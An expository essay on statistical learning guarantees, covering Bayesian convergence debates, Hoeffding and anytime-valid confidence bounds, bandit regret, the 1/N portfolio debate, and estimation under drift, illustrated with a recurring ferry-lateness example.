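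Even Freedman's better result is an asymptotic guarantee, and agents that satisfy it can disagree about almost everything after ten days. Laplace's rule gives the same predictions as adding one imaginary late day and one imaginary punctual day to the record. Suppose one agent instead adds 99 late days and one punctual day, while another adds one late day and 99 punctual ones. Both have priors that cover every value of p. After ten days with seven late, they predict as follows:

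| Imaginary days added | Calculation | Probability of a late ferry tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 99 late, 1 punctual | 106/110 | 0.96 |
| 1 late, 1 punctual | 8/12 | 0.67 |
| 1 late, 99 punctual | 8/110 | 0.07 |

The most extreme forecasts come within 0.05 of each other only after 1,860 days, or about five years.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two Bayesian agents see the same evidence and agree about which events have probability zero, each must be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to the two agents who differ by 0.89 about tomorrow's ferry, but it gives no date by which they will agree.

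The condition about zero probabilities is also stronger than it looks. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), on a proposed all-purpose prior for prediction, concludes that agents can hope to converge only if they already share substantive assumptions about the world. Nielsen and Rush Stewart found that relaxing the condition even slightly can let two agents' opinions polarize, even when they see the same evidence forever.

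### Whether certainty of success is arrogant

Belot thinks the certainty that these theorems require is a defect in Bayesianism. He considers an agent who sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence has a certain property. For the ferry, the property might be that its record of late and punctual days eventually settles into a repeating pattern. The agent can't tell this from any finite record, because every finite record could continue with or without such a pattern.

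Belot calls an agent open-minded about the question if, whatever it has seen, some further data would raise its probability for a repeating pattern to at least one half, and other data would lower it below one half. A sequence can defeat such an agent by alternately raising the probability to at least one half and lowering it below one half, so that the agent changes its mind forever. Belot proves that every Bayesian agent, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many sequences, and that open-minded agents fail on "typical" ones. Yet each agent gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails, so it can't consistently think both that its method is good and that there is some small chance of being misled forever.

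*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), also by Belot, makes a similar criticism of daily forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in the long run. Suppose the ferry's captain reads the agent's probability that the ferry will be late each morning, sails on time if it is 0.5 or higher, and sails late otherwise. No forecaster can be calibrated against this captain, but every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Belot grants that this is no special problem for a practical statistician, because long-run calibration has little to do with practical questions.

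The dispute is partly about what "typical" means. Belot defines it using a topological notion of size rather than probability. A set of records is negligible if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would keep the record out of the set whatever happened afterwards. A union of countably many such sets is also negligible. A property is typical if the records that lack it form a negligible set.

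Cisewski and colleagues show that, by this measure, the set of records in which a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run is negligible, although it has probability 1. In a record that is typical by this measure, the proportion of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. An agent that gave probability zero to every negligible set would therefore be certain, before seeing anything, that the ferry's proportion of late days will swing in this way, and no evidence could change its mind. Cisewski and colleagues conclude that the standards of modesty they attribute to Belot are self-defeating.

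Their argument is effective against the claim that failure is typical, but it doesn't affect Belot's simpler result that every agent has infinitely many possible failures and assigns them a total probability of zero. They propose a different test of modesty: whether agents who disagree would reach agreement by sharing evidence. By that test, an agent is immodest if no evidence could change its opinion.

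Lin's survey of the debate, *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025), counts Simon Huttegger among the philosophers who defended the traditional view against Belot. Huttegger replies that the worry largely disappears if one considers a large but finite number of observations. An agent can be 99% confident that its posterior will be within 0.01 of the correct value after some number of days, m. The remaining 1% allows for modesty at every date, and m gives the agent a date, which the limit theorem doesn't. But the agent calculates m from its own prior, so an agent that is already certain of a falsehood will set m at zero.

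Adam Elga replied to Belot by giving up countable additivity. In his example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, an agent expects a coin's chance of heads to change once, from 10% to 90% or from 90% to 10%. For the ferry, that would be a change in the chance of a late day. The agent is certain that the change will come, but for every date, it is certain that the change will come later. Countable additivity rules this out, because each date has probability 0 and infinitely many zeros can't add up to 1. After a long record with 10% of days late, the agent concludes that the long-run frequency will be 90%. If the ferry keeps running late 10% of the time, the agent's posterior will approach the wrong answer. Elga takes the example to show that a Bayesian can admit some chance of failing to converge. Cisewski and colleagues disagree, because at every date the agent is certain that the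 change is still to come, and so remains certain that it is approaching the truth.

In this example, the agent may be wrong about the limit, but it still gives a sensible forecast of 10% for tomorrow and for every other date it can name. Convergence results about the limit also need different assumptions from those about a finite number of trials. Leonard Savage proved a result of the finite kind, for independent trials and a finite list of hypotheses. It describes what happens with high probability after a large number of trials, and it doesn't need countable additivity. The stronger results about the limit generally do need it, though researchers are still working out exactly how much. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) rejects one proposed answer. An agent with a deadline can leave that question open, because its losses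 all fall on dates it can name.

### Lin's reply to "we are all dead in the long run"

A standard objection to judging beliefs by where they converge is the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Lin thinks the objection misunderstands what convergence is for. In his example, a scientist examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black, and assumes that a raven of another colour, if there is one, would eventually turn up. Under Lin's norm, the scientist's probability for the true answer should approach 1 as the evidence grows, whichever answer that is.

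Lin agrees that it would be bad advice to choose beliefs for their effects in the remote future, when the scientist will be dead. He treats the norm as a judgement about an imagined case. Suppose all ravens are black and the scientist has seen an enormous number of them. Surely the scientist should then be more than 90% confident that all ravens are black. The same seems true of 99%, or any other level below certainty, if the scientist has seen enough ravens. If it is true of every such level, the scientist's confidence should approach 1 as the number of ravens seen grows. This judgement doesn't require anyone to live forever. Philosophers also take seriously the question of whether a brain in a vat would have justified beliefs, even though the case is unrealistic.

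Bayesian updating, which philosophers call conditionalization, connects the imagined case to the present. Let p* be the prior probability that all ravens are black, and pᵢ the prior probability that the first raven of another colour is the i-th. After n black ravens, the probability that all are black is

p* / (1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)).

Let p* be the scientist's prior probability that all ravens are black, and let pᵢ be the prior probability that the first raven of another colour is the i-th one observed. As the scientist sees more ravens, all of them black, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 only if p* is greater than zero and p* and all the pᵢ add up to 1. Suppose instead that p* is 0.2 and the pᵢ add up to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that a raven of another colour exists but never turns up in the sequence of observations. The probability that all ravens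 are black can then never exceed one third, however many black ones the scientist sees. Lin's norm rules out this prior before the scientist has seen any ravens.

The norm has more striking consequences when an agent must fit a curve to data without assuming the curve's general shape. One approach is to use step functions, with twice as many steps in each successive model. Lin cites a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about countably additive priors that spread some probability throughout every such model. According to the theorem, an agent with such a prior converges on the true curve only if its prior probability for the k-th model falls faster than 1/k!, apart from a constant factor. This requirement is a form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. An agent that spread its prior almost evenly over ever more complex models would violate it.

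Lin's argument therefore excludes some priors for an agent with ten observations, because they would prevent the agent from learning the truth from any amount of data. But the priors that remain can support almost any prediction. Suppose the scientist gives probability 0.01 to all ravens being black and 0.98 to the first exception being the eleventh raven. The scientist divides the remaining 0.01 among the other possible positions of the first exception, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. This prior satisfies the norm. After ten black ravens, the scientist is 99% sure that the next one won't be black. If it is black, the scientist becomes 99.9% sure that every raven is.

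The same freedom exists for any prior that converges. An agent can multiply the probabilities of the hypotheses by factors between 1/1,000 and 1,000, then rescale them to add up to 1, and the new prior will also converge. This changes the odds between any two hypotheses by a factor of at most a million, which enough data will outweigh, though ten observations may not. The constraint on curve-fitting leaves a similar freedom, since the constant factor lets an agent set its priors for the first thousand models however it likes.

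Lin doesn't claim to have closed this gap, and he warns against treating a limit as an approximation that already holds. His example is the central limit theorem, which implies that the distribution of the proportion of heads in n coin tosses approaches a normal curve as n grows. The theorem alone doesn't show that the distribution is close to normal for the number of tosses one actually has.

With ten days of ferry records and p = 0.1, the normal curve can fail completely. There is a 35% chance that the ferry will be on time every day, which makes the sample proportion of late days zero. If the agent uses that proportion to calculate the standard error, it also gets zero. It would then report that the ferry is never late, with a margin of error of zero.

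## How many observations a guarantee needs

An agent with only ten days of data needs a guarantee that covers ten days, which a limit theorem can't give. Suppose that the ferry's chance p of running late never changes. The agent might have any of four guarantees about its estimate of p, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The estimate converges to p as the days go on.
- The estimate converges at a stated rate, such as an error that eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
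- After n days, the error is below a stated size with a stated probability. This is a finite-sample guarantee.
- With a stated probability, the error stays within its limit on every day, however long the agent watches. This is a time-uniform guarantee.

Guarantees of convergence are asymptotic. Even with a stated rate, they don't show how large the error is today.

### The error after a fixed number of days

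The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known finite-sample guarantee in 1963. For n independent observations between 0 and 1 with average p,

P( |X/n − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof uses an exponential of the error, which grows very fast. Let S be the number of late days minus the expected number, np. If the proportion is too high by ε or more, then S is at least nε, and for any positive λ, e^(λS) is at least e^(λnε). The chance that a positive quantity reaches k times its average is at most 1/k, and Hoeffding showed that the average of e^(λS) is at most e^(λ²n/8). The chance of an error this large is therefore at most e^(λ²n/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Including errors in the other direction doubles the bound to 2e^(−2nε²).

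For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the agent needs n ≥ ln 40/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 days. The normal approximation requires only 385 days, but it relies on a limit as n grows, while the bound used here holds for every p and every n. After ten days the margin is 0.43, so an agent that has seen no late ferries can report only that p is at most 0.43, not that p is zero.

Under this bound, extra precision requires more data than extra confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number of days needed, to 1,521, while halving the margin instead roughly quadruples it, to 2,952.

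### What a clean record rules out

An agent that has seen no failures can get a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agent can rule out any p that would make its record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For ten punctual days, the exact bound is 0.26.

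Excluding a one-in-a-thousand risk with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or more than eight years at one a day. Excluding a one-in-a-million risk takes about three million. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million trials even for the one-in-a-thousand risk, because it doesn't account for the low variance of a rare event's count.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. A system that is safe enough can easily fail once. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

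The 95% describes the method. If a system's failure rate were exactly one in a thousand, the method would wrongly clear it 5% of the time. The 95% does not by itself mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe. An agent that starts from Laplace's prior reaches nearly that conclusion from the same record. An agent with good reasons to expect failures to be rare can reach it from fewer observations, but then part of its confidence comes from the prior.

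### Averages that depend on rare days

The agent may care more about an event's average cost than how often it happens. Suppose a storm closes the harbour on one day in 1,000 and costs $1,000, while other days cost nothing. The average is $1 a day. By the same normal approximation, estimating this average to within a tenth takes about 384,000 days, more than a thousand years. After 385 days, there is a 68% chance that the agent has seen no storm and so estimates the average cost at zero.

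Quantities with heavy tails need even more observations because their extreme values, though rare, dominate the average. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance that a day's cost exceeds x is x^(−a) for every x above 1. If a is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The typical error of the sample average from n observations then shrinks in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a), which is slower than 1/√n.

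| Tail exponent a | True average | Days needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times as many |
| 1.25 | 5 | 32 times as many |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2,048 times as many |

The law of large numbers still applies in all three cases, so the estimate converges. If a is 1 or less, the true average is infinite and the sample average never converges.

Finite-sample guarantees exclude these cases by assumption. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range, and if the range is b times as wide, the same margin takes b² times as many observations. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) drops the limits on range and the requirement of independence, but assumes that each observation has the same expected value given the past and tails no heavier than those of a normal curve with a known spread. The agent has to know that spread in advance and can't reliably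 estimate it from a short record, because the days that would show the estimate is too small may not have happened yet.

### Checking every day

All these bounds apply to a date chosen in advance. Suppose the ferry company claims that p is 0.5. The agent tests the claim each evening and rejects it the first time the proportion of late days is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. If the claim is true, a single test on a fixed date wrongly rejects it about 5% of the time. Each further check adds another chance of a false rejection. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. An agent that checks forever is certain to reject a true claim, because the proportion will eventually be more than any fixed number of standard errors from 0.5.

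A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary 95% intervals, whose guarantee applies to each sample size separately. *The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (2025) traces the idea of a confidence sequence to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and uses it to let people stop when an interval is narrow enough or report the current one when the budget runs out. An agent whose deadline might move needs the same freedom, though it still has to decide when stopping is worthwhile.

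*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets out the simplest construction, which uses Hoeffding's inequality every day but divides the 5% allowance for error among the days. Day n might get 0.05/(n(n + 1)), which is 2.5% on the first day and 0.83% on the second. These shares add up to 5%, so the chance that the bound ever fails is at most 5%. But each day's share is small, which makes the intervals wide.

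*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes a more economical approach based on betting. For each candidate value of p, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, since otherwise quitting at $20 would be a way to profit on average from fair bets. The agent therefore discards every value of p against which the gambler has reached $20. One version, which averages over many sizes of bet, gives a margin of

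√( (1 + 1/n) × ln(20√(n + 1)) / 2n ).

| Method, at 95% confidence | Margin after 30 days | Margin after 385 days | Days for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, one planned date | 0.18 | 0.05 | 385 |
| Hoeffding, one planned date | 0.25 | 0.07 | 738 |
| Betting, every day | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1,319 |
| Hoeffding with a divided allowance, every day | 0.42 | 0.14 | 4,062 |

An agent that will check on only ten dates, all fixed in advance, can split the 5% chance of error equally among them and reach a margin of 0.05 with 1,199 days. The extra width needed for repeated checks also depends on the data. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of software for running AI agents, ordinary upper bounds on two rates were 0.066 and 0.074, while bounds valid at every sample size were 0.192 and 0.214, almost three times as large. The extra width was necessary in the study's simulations,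 where intervals cut to 60% of their width contained the true value at every check in only about 26% of runs.

Some confidence sequences use the normal approximation, so their coverage across all sample sizes is guaranteed only asymptotically. An agent with thirty days of data has to check whether it is using one of these.

### Guarantees that start too late

The gap between what is guaranteed in the long run and what is guaranteed by a given date is wider for agents that learn by acting. Theorists usually measure such an agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew the best course from the start. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. They proved that if a method eventually does well on every problem in a class, its regret in the long run grows at least as fast as K ln T, where T is the number of decisions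 and K depends on the problem. Theorists call a method that achieves this rate asymptotically optimal.

Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their situation. They also criticize the theory they extend because it requires only that a learner eventually approach the best course of action. The burn-in, the period before the guaranteed rate applies, can therefore be arbitrarily long, so a method that is optimal in theory can be too slow to use.

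An asymptotically optimal method from 1988 tried every policy in turn. A policy specifies an action for every situation, so two possible actions in each of thirty situations give more than a billion policies. Trying one a day would take 2.9 million years. Burnetas and Katehakis objected to this in 1997 and proposed a replacement, which in 2022 Maillard and a colleague criticized as impractical. Boone and Maillard point out that the lower bound can also overstate regret. Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues analysed, acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis and can have less regret than K ln T even over long periods.

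*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) makes the burn-in explicit. Its guarantee becomes useful only after f(t), a function of time used by the method, exceeds a number D that the agent doesn't know. The asymptotic guarantee is best when f grows as slowly as possible, but slower growth makes the burn-in longer. If f(t) is the logarithm of the logarithm of t and D is 3, the burn-in lasts about 530 million decisions. No choice of f solves the problem, because for every time horizon and every method, some problem in the class makes regret grow in proportion to time.

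A method designed for unlimited data can therefore do worse than a cruder one before the deadline. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues that greedy methods can have this advantage, even though they choose whatever looks best so far and sometimes settle on the wrong option for good. Suppose a greedy agent has a 10% chance of settling on an option that yields 0.05 less reward per day. Its average regret is 0.005 a day, so a rival that gives up 10 units of reward exploring to avoid the mistake catches up only after 2,000 days.

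Most of these results also concern average regret. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that asymptotically optimal methods can have heavy-tailed regret, meaning that very bad outcomes are not especially rare. An agent with only one history may therefore do very badly even when the method's average regret is low.

### Dividing money equally

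Investment offers a clear practical case of a method that needs more data than anyone has. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and variance. To use his method, an investor must know each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets varies together. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simplest alternative is to put an equal share of the money, 1/N, into each of N assets, which requires none of these numbers.

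In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this equal split with fourteen models of portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly returns. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the models. One estimates everything from past returns and ignores the error in those estimates. Three are Bayesian. Three restrict the estimates, for example by ignoring average returns and minimizing variance. Four limit or forbid short selling, which is betting that an asset's price will fall. The other three mix simpler portfolios or guard against the worst of several priors.

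The data covered American sectors and industries, the stock markets of eight countries, three broad American portfolios, and three versions of a set that groups American shares by company size and by book value relative to price. Most records ran from 1963 to 2004. Each month, the test fitted each model to the previous 120 months and recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation. The draft reports results for twelve models and six datasets, since the others were nearly duplicates.

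| Dataset | Equal split | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, at the time | Minimum variance, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| American industries | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Eight countries | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Three broad portfolios | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Size and value, one added factor | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
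| Size and value, four added factors | 0.18 | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.36 |

Markowitz's model beats the equal split on every dataset when it is fitted to the whole record. An investor who could use only earlier returns would have done worse with it than with the equal split on every dataset, though only barely on the three broad portfolios. None of the models consistently beat the equal split, but some did on particular datasets. On the last one, minimum variance without short selling had twice the equal split's Sharpe ratio, a statistically significant difference.

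Small errors do so much damage because the optimizer adjusts the portfolio as if they were real differences in return. In the draft's example, two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula recommends putting 635% of the money into it and selling short 535% in the other. An error of one point is ordinary, since with a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of returns give a standard error of 6.3 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 400 years of returns.

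DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how long an investor would have to collect data before Markowitz's method could be expected to win. If only the average returns are unknown, the equal split is better on average when

N/M > S² − E²,

where M is the number of months of data, S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and E is the equal split's. The left side is the cost of estimation and the right side is the gain from optimizing. With values meant to resemble the American stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, the break-even point for 25 assets is 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. Estimating the variances and correlations as well makes the wait a little longer. The headline figures are about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, or 250 and 500 years. In practice, investors used 60 or 120 months.

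These figures depend heavily on S and E. With S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, the wait for 25 assets falls to about 320 months, even when the investor must also estimate the variances and correlations. In one of the draft's simulated markets, the wait rises to 29,227 months, but even perfect knowledge would improve the Sharpe ratio there by only 2%, so an investor would lose little by never optimizing. The calculation averages over imagined repetitions of the investor's history and assumes normally distributed returns. The authors recommend the equal split as a benchmark and don't claim it is the best strategy. They expect it to lose when assets are few, records are long and the gain from optimizing is large.

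### Critics and replications

The main objection is that the test gave the optimizer bad inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the use of short, recent samples to estimate average returns, which often produces implausible expectations. They found that optimized portfolios beat equally weighted ones when the estimates came from longer samples, or even from simple but plausible assumptions. They repeated the argument in 2025, on the website of an asset manager where two of them hold positions, and described the inputs as five-year extrapolations. DeMiguel and colleagues mainly used ten years of data, and several of their models ignored average returns altogether and still didn't consistently beat equal weighting. The objection is nevertheless compatible with DeMiguel and colleagues' explanation, because if an investor does better by replacing the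 estimates with reasonable assumptions, the recent data were too few to estimate from.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly finds that investors with modest forecasting ability, who have information beyond the sample averages, gain substantially from optimizing. *It's All in the Timing* (Kirby and Ostdiek, 2012) objects that the research design concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme amounts of trading. In that paper's tests, Markowitz's approach often won, although trading costs could remove its advantage.

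The choice of datasets is another source of doubt, but the best-documented criticism is of studies that favor optimizing over the equal split. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, tested thirteen rules whose inventors claimed they beat the equal split. All thirteen did so on a popular dataset of 25 portfolios grouped by size and value. Li then drew 6,000 datasets at random from American shares. None of the rules beat the equal split significantly in more than 10% of them, and most did significantly worse on average. DeMiguel and colleagues used twenty of the same 25 portfolios in their size-and-value datasets, where the optimizers they tested had some of their clearest wins. Li also found that past returns help to predict when optimizing will beat the equal split. A rule that used them to switch between the two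 did beat the equal split.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a theoretical reason for results like these. The usual estimated strategies can't reach the best possible Sharpe ratio when there are many assets relative to the sample size. But if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away, the equal split approaches the best portfolio as assets are added.

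Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with returns up to 2023 and again found that no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset. More strategies beat it than in the original test, however. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on the size-and-value data with four added factors, compared with 0.19 for the equal split, but on American industries it had 0.06 compared with 0.22. They attribute the extra wins to higher volatility. That explanation is doubtful, because Li's analysis shows that higher volatility, all else equal, reduces what the equal split loses by not optimizing.

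Letting the sample grow to include all earlier returns also produced no consistent winner. An investor in 2026 who wanted the full 3,000 months would need returns going back to 1776, and would have to assume they came from the same distribution as today's.

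## When the world changes while the data are collected

An agent that counts late ferries for 385 days, like an investor who relies on centuries of returns, has to assume that p stays the same throughout. But p can change as engines wear out, harbours get busier and companies rewrite their timetables. When it does, many of the days in a longer record reflect an earlier value of p.

Suppose p rises by 0.001 a day, from 0.30 to nearly 0.69 over the 385 days. The average of the observations is a good estimate of p in the middle of that period. By tomorrow the observations will be 193 days old on average, so the same estimate will be about 0.19 too low for tomorrow's p. The usual formula still gives a margin of error of 0.05, because it accounts only for chance. A confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the agent checks, doesn't correct for outdated observations either.

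### How far back to look

The simplest remedy is a window, in which the agent uses only the r most recent days of data. Its estimate then contains two kinds of error. Statistical error comes from having few observations. With p near one half, its typical size is 0.5/√r, the standard error from before. Drift error comes from using observations made before the world changed. If p moves by D a day in one direction, the drift error is D(r + 1)/2, because by tomorrow the observations will be (r + 1)/2 days old on average.

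A longer window reduces the statistical error and increases the drift error. Chance is as likely to push the estimate up as down, so the squares of the two errors add:

mean squared error = 0.25/r + D²(r + 1)²/4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r²(r + 1) = 0.5/D². If p moves by 0.001 a day, the best window is about 79 days, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.07. If p moves by 0.01 a day, the best window is about 17 days and the typical error is 0.15.

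| Window, days | Statistical error | Typical error, p moving 0.001 a day | Typical error, p moving 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.17 |
| 17 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.18 |
| 79 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.40 |
| 385 | 0.025 | 0.195 | impossible, since p would leave the range 0 to 1 |

An agent with ten years of logbooks predicts no better than one with 79 days of them, because it should ignore anything older than 79 days. More observations per day would help, though. If ten ferries sailed each day with the same p, the best window would shrink to about 37 days and the typical error would fall to 0.03.

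The agent only needs to get the window roughly right. At a drift rate of 0.001 a day, any window between 50 and 120 days keeps the typical error below 0.076, which is about 10% above the minimum. An agent that misjudges the drift rate by a factor of nearly two therefore loses little accuracy.

This calculation assumes that p keeps moving in one direction and that the agent doesn't exploit this. An agent that was sure of the direction could fit a rising line and remove the lag, but if p reversed direction, the line would make the forecast worse. If p wanders at random, as the underlying delay did in the filtering example, old observations lose their value more slowly. p may also only appear to drift, for example when lateness depends on tides that the agent doesn't track.

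### The cube-root law

The same trade-off applies to an agent that learns a whole prediction rule, such as one that uses the wind to predict whether the ferry will be late. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, measure the complexity of a collection of rules by its VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, v is 2 for the collection of rules "late if the wind is above some speed" and "late if the wind is below some speed", for every choice of speed. These rules can label two days with different wind speeds in all four ways, but they can't label three days, in order of wind speed, as late, punctual and late.

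Let D now be the most that any rule's error rate can change in one step. Up to constant factors, the statistical error with a window of r is √(v/r) and the drift error is at most rD. Their sum is close to its minimum when they are equal:

√(v/r) = rD, so r = (v/D²)^(1/3), and the error is of order (vD)^(1/3).

The ferry figures follow this law. Making the drift ten times faster roughly doubled the error, from 0.07 to 0.15, and the cube root of ten is about 2.15. To halve its error, an agent needs a world that changes one-eighth as fast or a collection of rules one-eighth as complex.

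Rakesh Barve and Philip Long showed in 1996 that no method can achieve a lower order of error in general if the agent knows only an upper bound on the drift per step. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the corresponding limit for estimating the probabilities of k possible outcomes (two for the ferry). With steady drift, the error stops falling at a level that depends on D, so the agent never converges on the truth, however long the record grows.

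These lower bounds describe the worst pattern of drift for each method, and some patterns are much easier. If p alternated between 0.50 and 0.51, it would move by 0.01 every day, but ten years of data would usually give an estimate within about 0.02 of the truth. An agent that knew only the daily rate of drift would use 17 days of data and have a typical error of 0.12.

The cube root also appears in harder problems. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies rules that separate two kinds of case with a flat boundary, when some recorded labels are wrong. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, its method's error is within order D^(1/3) of the lowest possible, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the problem.

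### Letting the data choose the window

The formula for the best window requires D, which the agent rarely knows. It can't measure D directly, because each day supplies one outcome and the agent can learn almost nothing about that day's p from a single late ferry. In 2019 Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang asked whether a method could choose the window well without being given the drift in advance, and Mazzetto and Upfal later found one.

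Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each step it compares the average over the last r days with the average over the last 2r days. If the averages differ by no more than an allowance for chance, it doubles the window and compares again. Otherwise it stops and keeps the r-day window.

Suppose the ferry was late on 22 of the last 32 days, 43 of the last 64 and 63 of the last 128. The first two averages are close, at 0.69 and 0.67, so the agent moves from 32 days to 64. The average over 128 days is 0.49, which is lower than the 64-day average by 0.18, or about four standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference, so the agent stops at 64 days and puts the probability of a late ferry at 0.67.

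This works because the agent only has to know whether doubling the window would help. Doubling reduces the statistical error by a known amount. It may increase the drift error, but by no more than the difference between the true averages for the two windows, and the agent can estimate that difference from the data. If the averages agree, doubling can't do much harm. If they clearly disagree, p must have changed noticeably within the last 2r days, so a longer window is unlikely to be much better.

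Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, with a stated probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly. If p never changes, the agent will probably keep doubling its window until the next one wouldn't fit in the record, and will do almost as well as if it had known p was fixed. A method that sets its window from an assumed drift rate would keep discarding good data even then.

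The constant factor is a serious weakness for an agent with a short record. The proof allows the error to reach 21 times a benchmark in which the statistical error has itself been multiplied by 21. The allowance for chance is also large. For the ferry, with a 5% chance of failure, it exceeds 0.5 at every window up to 512 days. The averages over r and 2r days can't differ by more than 0.5, because the shorter window is half of the longer one. An agent with a 385-day record would therefore always choose a 256-day window, whatever p had done. If p rose by 0.001 a day, the agent's typical error would be 0.13, almost twice the minimum. In practice the agent would use a smaller allowance, such as a few standard errors, and the proof would no longer apply.

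Even with a well-chosen window, the agent can't put a margin of error on its estimate, because the bound on the error includes the drift error, which remains unknown. The algorithm also can't detect a change that happened yesterday, since only one observation reflects it. The guarantee applies to the p behind the latest observation, and tomorrow's p could be different. The proof also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If storms make the ferry late for a week at a time, the agent may mistake a storm for drift.

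To use the original algorithm, one must also know how fast the statistical error shrinks. For a distribution over many outcomes, this requires knowing the number of outcomes. Mazzetto's 2024 version estimates the error from the data and compares each new window with the shorter ones it has accepted. It can therefore be used for an online shop whose list of products keeps changing.

### Sudden changes and false alarms

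A window suits a world that changes gradually. If a new timetable raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 overnight, the agent should discard everything before that date. But it has to infer the date from the outcomes, and a run of late ferries may be chance. The agent will keep throwing away good data if it reacts to every short run, but waiting until it is sure will mean weeks of forecasts from the wrong p.

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's method raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. It was easy to use but slow to detect small changes, because it ignored earlier measurements. E. S. Page later proposed CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up the evidence over time.

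For the ferry, the agent keeps a running score that starts at zero. A late day is twice as likely under the new timetable as under the old one, so the agent adds ln 2, or 0.69. A punctual day is more likely under the old timetable, so the agent subtracts ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56. If the score falls below zero, the agent resets it to zero. Before the change, these steps average −0.18 a day, so the score stays near zero most of the time. After the change, they average +0.19 a day, so the score climbs until it crosses a threshold b and the agent raises the alarm.

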